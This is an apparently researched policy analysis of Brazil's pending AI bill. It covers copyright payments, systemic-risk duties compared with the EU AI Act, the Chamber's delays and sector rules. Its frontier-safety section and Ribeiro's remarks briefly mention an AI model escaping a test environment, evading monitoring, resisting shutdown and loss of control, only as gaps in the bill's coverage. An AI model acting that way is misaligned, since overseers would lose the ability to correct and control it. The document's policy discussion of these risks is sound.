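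Creators had campaigned for these rules since at least April 2024, when Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record companies' association, and other groups wrote to senators. They asked for payment, authorisation before any use, and narrow exceptions, if any. The singers and composers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at the July hearing, where Google and the banking federation also spoke. A group led by the producer Paula Lavigne met Pacheco. At the final committee meeting, Rodrigues read out a list of supporters that included Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and the actress Fernanda Torres. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that artists also attended the floor vote.

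Pro-Música Brasil later wrote that Gomes had accepted the letter's suggestions. He did accept those on payment, but only partly accepted those on authorisation. The Senate text lets an owner forbid a use, but it does not state that a developer must ask first. Brazil's existing copyright law generally requires permission, so a court reading the two together might still require developers to ask.

Creators argue that their work is a raw material like any other. Costa compared it to iron for a steelmaker and said that companies should not get it for free, especially to build machines that imitate the people who made it. Book publishers added, in a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, that licensing is workable because AI companies already approach them for licences. This shows that licensing is workable for large catalogues with a known owner, but it is weaker evidence for the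 millions of web pages and photographs whose owners are difficult to find.

Developers and their allies in the Senate wanted much more freedom to train models on copyrighted works. An amendment by Mecias de Jesus would have let AI developers mine works they had lawfully accessed, and its wording closely follows Singapore's permissive copyright law of 2021. Supporters of such exceptions argue that a model learns patterns from works without replacing them, and that having to pay for works would put Brazilian developers at a disadvantage against rivals who train abroad. The second argument has some merit, because the Senate text does not make clear whether a company that trains its model abroad would owe anything. If it would not, the cost would fall mainly on companies that train in Brazil.

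Gomes rejected that amendment. The Senate also rejected another by de Jesus, which would have let owners refuse the use of individual works by automatic means. De Jesus argued that this would help both owners and developers. That seems right, because without a standard signal that software can read, a songwriter would have to tell each developer separately, and a developer could not easily check who had refused.

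Marcos Rogério agreed that creators deserved protection but wanted it in the copyright law, because two special laws on the same subject could conflict. The Ministry of Culture has since defended the chapter at a hearing, arguing in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados that unclear rules lead to expensive and unpredictable lawsuits. Clearer rules would help, but the Senate text leaves the price and much of the disclosure duty to later negotiation and regulation.

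### General-purpose and generative AI

The filed text only briefly mentioned general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The jurists had finished it a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Senate text adds a section on these systems and on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code.

Under Article 29, the developer must assess the system's likely level of risk, including any "systemic risk". If there is one, Article 30 applies before commercial release. The developer must then:

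- describe the model, and document the tests used to find and manage reasonably foreseeable risks;
- document the risks that remain;
- use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data;
- take steps to reduce energy use and waste;
- give other companies clear technical documentation and instructions.

Senator Alessandro Vieira got the clause on clear documentation added and these duties extended to generative AI. Four amendments from other senators would have limited the duties to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected the amendments, saying the text already limited the duties to systems with systemic risk.

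In the version of 3 December, Gomes defined systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system "with significant impact" on individual and social rights. The text gives no measure of size or ability, and the developer makes the first judgement of whether a system poses such a risk.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per training token (a fragment of text). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below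 it. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

A computing threshold is crude, because newer methods can make a small model as capable as an older large one, but a company can calculate in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. Under the Brazilian definition, a modest image generator might count as a systemic risk because it harms many people's privacy, while the developer of a far more powerful model could argue that its model is not a systemic risk.

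The duties also differ. The EU requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content for all general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones. For systemic-risk models, it adds adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Article 30 has no equivalent requirement to test models adversarially or protect them from theft. The aims differ too, as the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, while the Brazilian definition focuses on fundamental rights.

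### Frontier AI safety

The committee paid little attention to the dangers at the center of much of the international debate about the most advanced, or "frontier", models. At its final meeting, senators discussed deepfakes, jobs, copyright and free speech, but nobody raised the possibility that a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

The bill largely covers incident reporting. Article 42 requires companies to report serious security incidents, including risks to life, disruption of critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. Marcos Rogério tried to remove the part on rights, information integrity and democracy, but Gomes refused. The bill leaves the deadline to regulators. It is doubtful whether a near miss would count, for example if a model got out of a test environment but harmed nobody.

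The bill partly covers **dangerous-capability testing**. Article 30 requires developers of systemic-risk models to document tests for foreseeable risks, which could include help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the article does not name these dangers, require outside testers or set a test result that would block release. A regulator could add detail, since life and safety are fundamental rights in Brazil. Article 31, which the Senate deleted because of the dispute over free speech, would have given the regulator a firmer basis, because it required developers to identify risks to all fundamental rights, not only speech.

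**Models used only inside the company that develops them** are mostly outside the bill. The research exclusion in Article 1 covers them until they go into service, and the duties in Article 30 are tied to commercial release. A company could argue that an unreleased model that writes the company's software is still in development. A regulator could answer that the model is already in service and the company is its deployer. Even then, only the general rules would apply, unless the company used the model for something on the high-risk list, such as managing staff.

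The bill does not treat **loss of human control** as a danger in its own right. Article 8 requires human supervision of high-risk systems, so that people can understand them and intervene. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Pacheco's home state, praised this emphasis. The article would help if a hospital's diagnostic tool kept making mistakes. But an AI agent that writes code or runs a company's computers is not automatically high-risk, and no article requires a developer to test whether a model would evade monitoring or resist being switched off. The filed text included a principle on systemic risks, which Gomes's December text shortened to the prevention, precaution and mitigation of "risks and harm".

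## Why has the Chamber of Deputies not passed the bill?

The immediate reason is that the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, has not presented his report, so his committee has nothing to vote on. A search up to 5 December 2026 found no report, official draft or date for a vote. The deeper causes of the delay are a constitutional problem that the Senate left unsolved and disputes over copyright, cost and the regulator's power.

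### Hearings and missed deadlines

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill goes to a special committee if more than three permanent committees would otherwise have to examine it. Speaker Hugo Motta signed the act creating one for this bill on 29 April, according to the Chamber's records. The committee began work on 20 May, chaired by Luísa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, belongs to the centre-right Progressistas party and comes from Paraíba, Motta's home state. He was previously the Chamber's rapporteur for the tax reform.

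The Chamber's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, followed by the report and a committee vote. The hearings kept roughly to schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September, including one on generative AI and copyright. But the committee was still holding seminars on 24 November, when it met in Fortaleza, according to a summary by two Chamber consultants, Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*.

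Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on a timetable, with the report due on 19 May 2026 and a floor vote on 27 May. They missed both dates. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

Motta tried again in June, aiming for a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (PB Agora, 2026). On 9 June he told reporters that there would be no vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the floor agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

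The blocked agenda was a temporary obstacle. Some urgent presidential measures stop most other votes if the Chamber does not vote on them within 45 days. The talks with the Senate matter more, because the bill began there and the Senate will decide on any changes the deputies make. Without an agreement, the Chamber could spend months on a compromise, and the Senate could then restore its own text.

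By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, when all 513 Chamber seats were up for election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By 1 October, the Chamber had attached 37 other AI bills to Pacheco's, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Ribeiro's report has to deal with all of them. Pacheco's bill heads the package because the Chamber's rules give a Senate bill precedence over deputies' bills on the same subject.

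By 3 December the Chamber had passed another contested technology bill, on competition in digital markets, so the elections do not explain why the AI bill has not passed in the weeks since they were held. The competition bill had two advantages. The government had proposed it, so nobody could object that Congress was giving new powers to a federal body on its own initiative. It also strengthens an established regulator, the competition authority Cade. Motta stressed that the competition bill's text expressly forbids interference with content moderation or free expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The Senate had already made a similar concession in the AI bill, so concerns about free speech alone are unlikely to be delaying it.

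### What happens in February 2027

The ordinary session of Congress ends on 22 December, and the newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber shelves most unfinished bills at the end of a four-year legislature, but Pacheco's bill survives because Article 105 of the Chamber's rules exempts bills that came from the Senate or another branch of government.

The special committee will end with the legislature, as temporary committees do. The next speaker could create a new one, with a new chair and rapporteur, who could use the 2025 hearings but would not have to follow Ribeiro's work. The Chamber could also approve urgent treatment and hear a rapporteur's opinion directly on the floor, either before Christmas or in the new legislature. That would be faster but would leave most deputies little time to study an eighty-article text.

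### The constitutional problem

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create ministries or other federal bodies. The Supreme Court applies similar reasoning to the duties of existing bodies. It held in 2016 that a legislator's bill may cost the government money as long as it does not deal with the structure or duties of government bodies. If a legislator proposes a bill that only the president may propose, the president's signature does not make it valid.

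The problem arose when Congress tried to create the ANPD. It included the authority in the data protection law it passed in 2018, but President Michel Temer vetoed those articles because the proposal had not come from the executive. He then created the authority himself by provisional measure that December.

Pacheco's bill also came from a legislator. If it became law as it stands, a company that the ANPD had fined could argue in court that Congress had no right to give the ANPD that power. The Senate text tries to reduce the risk by *authorising* the executive to set up the SIA, the system of regulators that the ANPD would coordinate. But it also lists the ANPD's new duties in detail, and a court would examine those duties.

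In December 2025 the government sent the Chamber a separate bill that creates the SIA and formally names the ANPD as its coordinator. This largely answers the objection, but each bill now depends on the other. Pacheco's bill alone would impose duties on companies but leave the regulator's authority in doubt, and the government's bill alone would leave the regulator with no AI law to enforce. Because presidential bills start in the Chamber, it has the last word on who enforces the rules, while the Senate has the last word on the rules themselves. Both houses therefore have a reason to agree on the two bills in advance.

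The objection may excuse some of the delay in 2025, but it is a weaker excuse for 2026 because deputies have had the remedy available all year.

### What the deputies disagree about

**Copyright** is the dispute that shows the clearest sign of a possible change. In IAB Nacional's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), the copyright committee of a national lawyers' institute examined in July 2026 the possible removal of the bill's whole copyright section, Articles 62 to 66. Removing it would end the bill's promise of payment to creators, and artists and publishers would probably turn against a bill they helped to pass. Keeping it would leave developers with a cost that nobody can yet calculate, because the bill sets no payment rates. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported that experts and government representatives at an August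 debate wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. That aim is broad enough for almost everyone in Congress to accept, so it does little to settle who pays.

Deputies could also move the section to a separate copyright bill, as Marcos Rogério wanted in the Senate. That might let the rest of the bill pass, but creators would lose their leverage, since the separate bill could stall for years.

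**The regulatory burden** divides business groups and rights groups, and Ribeiro has mostly argued for flexibility. His critics think he is too close to the industry. ICL Notícias' *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026) reported that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and was rapporteur for a bill giving tax breaks to data centres. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the deputy of hollowing out AI regulation while trying to block the digital markets bill.

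The visits are a fair reason to examine the rapporteur's report closely when it appears. The tax breaks are weaker evidence, because the federal government proposed them. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that he also declined to put them in the AI bill. Until he publishes a text, nobody outside the negotiations can check whether he has weakened the bill.

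**How much power the ANPD should have** depends partly on its capacity. Since 2025 the agency has also been responsible for enforcing a new law on children's online safety. Regulating AI would add impact assessments, incident reports and general rules for the whole economy to its work. The government's bill settles who should coordinate the system, but the agency would still need engineers and inspectors. Giving more of the work to sector regulators would relieve the ANPD, but similar systems in health, banking and telecoms could then face different rules.

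### What the Lula government wants

The government supports a law with a regulator. It wrote the SIA bill, and its Ministry of Culture defends the copyright section. President Lula has spoken about AI in much darker terms than Pacheco has. In June 2026 he called AI a monster that would escape human control, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026).

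But the government also wants Brazil to build and host more AI. Its data-centre scheme, Redata, was originally expected to cost R$7.2 billion in lost tax revenue between 2026 and 2028, according to ICL Notícias. Planned spending under the Brazilian AI Plan, presented in July 2024, is larger, at about R$23 billion over four years. Of this, R$13.8 billion is for business innovation and R$5.8 billion is for infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer. Most of the rest is for training and public services, and about R$103 million, less than half a percent of the total, is for supporting regulation and governance.

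The government can carry out the plan without the bill, because the plan spends money and puts no legal duties on companies. The bill would create duties and rights but has no comparable funding. A start-up might receive support under the plan to build a diagnostic tool and later have to do an impact assessment under the bill. The two fit together if the rules arrive early enough to shape the tool's design, but the government is already spending the money while the bill is stalled.

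### Is the Senate text too weak, too costly or too European?

Rights groups have a strong argument that the Senate's changes to the high-risk list removed rights as well as paperwork. The bill grants the rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review only for high-risk systems, so people refused a loan lost those rights when the Senate left out credit scoring. People whose posts are made less visible by a recommendation algorithm lost them too. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) gave the special committee proposals for strengthening the text in September 2025.

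On credit, at least, the rights groups are right that the Senate text leaves a gap. Defenders of the text can point to Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, which lets people ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated processing and specifically mentions credit profiles. But this gives loan applicants less protection. In 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement for a human reviewer, so a bank could answer the request with another automated check. A bank could also argue that the decision was not *solely* automated if an employee had approved it.

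Business critics say the bill promises predictability but could produce the opposite. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued in May that this might happen if the Chamber left the text unchanged. The Senate text partly supports this argument because it leaves the deadline for explanations, the relief for small firms and much of the detail of impact assessments to later regulation.

One reply to this objection is that businesses asked for some of this openness. A detailed law would be easier to budget for, but it would become outdated sooner and suit small firms less well. A better answer would be to require the ANPD to publish its main rules well before the duties begin. The Senate text delays most duties for two years, which allows time for this, but a slow regulator could use up the whole period.

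We found no study that estimates the Senate text's cost to Brazilian companies with figures and a stated method. In its study, FIEMG, the Minas Gerais industry federation, discusses the bill's potential impact on companies and asks for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights. The nearest figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. These figures do not apply well to Brazil, where wages are lower and the required documents are different, but they suggest why a flat cost per system worries small developers more than large ones.

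The third criticism is that Brazil is importing rules designed for a richer market with stronger regulators. This criticism gained force in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. If Europe needs more time to apply those rules, Brazil's smaller regulator may need it too.

Defenders of the adaptation point to what the Brazilian text adds, especially its single chapter of rights for affected people and its emphasis on discrimination. Albino (2026) takes a middle view in *Regular a IA é disputar quem organiza o nosso futuro*, arguing that Brazil can respond to foreign regulatory models with rules based on its own circumstances, without copying them. In practice, each borrowed rule needs a Brazilian institution able to apply it. The rights chapter does fairly well on this point because Brazilian courts and consumer bodies already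 handle similar claims, but supervising the developers of general-purpose models would be new work for the ANPD.

Brazil might also influence other countries. Ribeiro presented it as a possible international reference at a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). No document was found showing that any other Latin American bill draws on Brazil's.

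### Ribeiro's "living law"

Ribeiro's public remarks are the best available guide to what he might change. In Lisbon in June, he called for a "living law" on AI (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). He developed the idea at a conference in Brasília on 11 November, arguing that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology, so the rules need flexible mechanisms for frequent updates (Borges, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, 2026).

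He also raised the danger of losing control of AI systems, which the Senate text does not treat separately. He said that some large companies have difficulty controlling their own systems, and that leaders of AI companies, including in the United States, are worried about "the risk of losing control". In his view, people must not delegate their own responsibilities to machines.

These remarks go further than anything Pacheco is known to have said about AI, but Ribeiro did not propose a specific rule. Congress could, for example, require developers to test the most capable models for loss of control. Updatable rules would suit this duty because the tests change quickly. Congress could put the duty in the law and let the regulator revise the tests.

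Leaving more to regulation makes the law more flexible, but it also makes the rules harder for companies to predict and gives more power to an overstretched ANPD. Lobbying would also move from Congress, where amendments and many of the debates are public, to the regulator. It matters which parts are flexible, because a regulator can sensibly update a technical test every year, but people's right to contest a decision should not change that often.

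### What applies in the meantime

Brazil already has some rules for AI, though they cover particular sectors and problems. Data protection and consumer law apply to AI systems as they do to other products. The Superior Electoral Court has banned deepfakes in campaigns since 2024, and Startupi describes the court's demands on companies for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe.

TozziniFreire's survey of the main sector rules includes a Federal Council of Medicine resolution, adopted in February 2026, that came into force on 26 August. The resolution treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. It bans AI systems from communicating a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to a patient, which the Senate text does not. Hospitals and clinics that develop or hire AI systems must set up internal governance.

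The telecoms regulator, Anatel, has required companies since 2025 to respect eight principles when they use AI, including non-discrimination, privacy and explainability. The principles cover customer-service bots, fraud detection and network management. They are binding, but they are broad, so customers would find them harder to rely on than a specific right to an explanation. In July 2026 the securities regulator, CVM, created a technology division whose work includes guidelines for advanced analytical and computing tools.

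The ANPD has meanwhile been running an AI sandbox with three companies:

- Metatext, whose Guardion.AI platform protects autonomous AI agents against security threats;
- Synapse AI, which is developing a system for managing railways in real time;
- Prevvine Tecnologia, which makes a medical tool based on customised language models.

The first cycle, which began on 18 March 2026, covered setting up the test environments and identifying technical, legal and operational problems. To reduce risk, Metatext is using synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Synapse replaces identifying details with codes and works in secure environments. Prevvine has medical professionals assess its system with a tool called HarpIA. In its first report, published on 2 July, the ANPD found that the companies needed to communicate better with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which takes part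 in the project. Later cycles cover security, transparency and data governance, and the sandbox runs until December 2026.

Three companies are too few to show how the bill would work across the economy, but the sandbox gives the ANPD practice before it has to write rules for everyone. The agency has also started with the kinds of system that would be hard to regulate under a future law, including autonomous agents.

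The Chamber is also legislating on AI piecemeal. In June 2026, its science and technology committee approved a separate bill on AI consumers' rights, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would require transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination. If it became law before Pacheco's bill, Congress would have to reconcile two overlapping sets of rights.

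The sector rules would do little to help the job applicant whom a supermarket's ranking tool rejects, and no AI regulator covers hiring. She could ask for a review under the data protection law, but the supermarket might answer that a manager made the final choice. She would have no general right to an explanation of the ranking, and neither the supermarket nor the software company would have to publish an algorithmic impact assessment.
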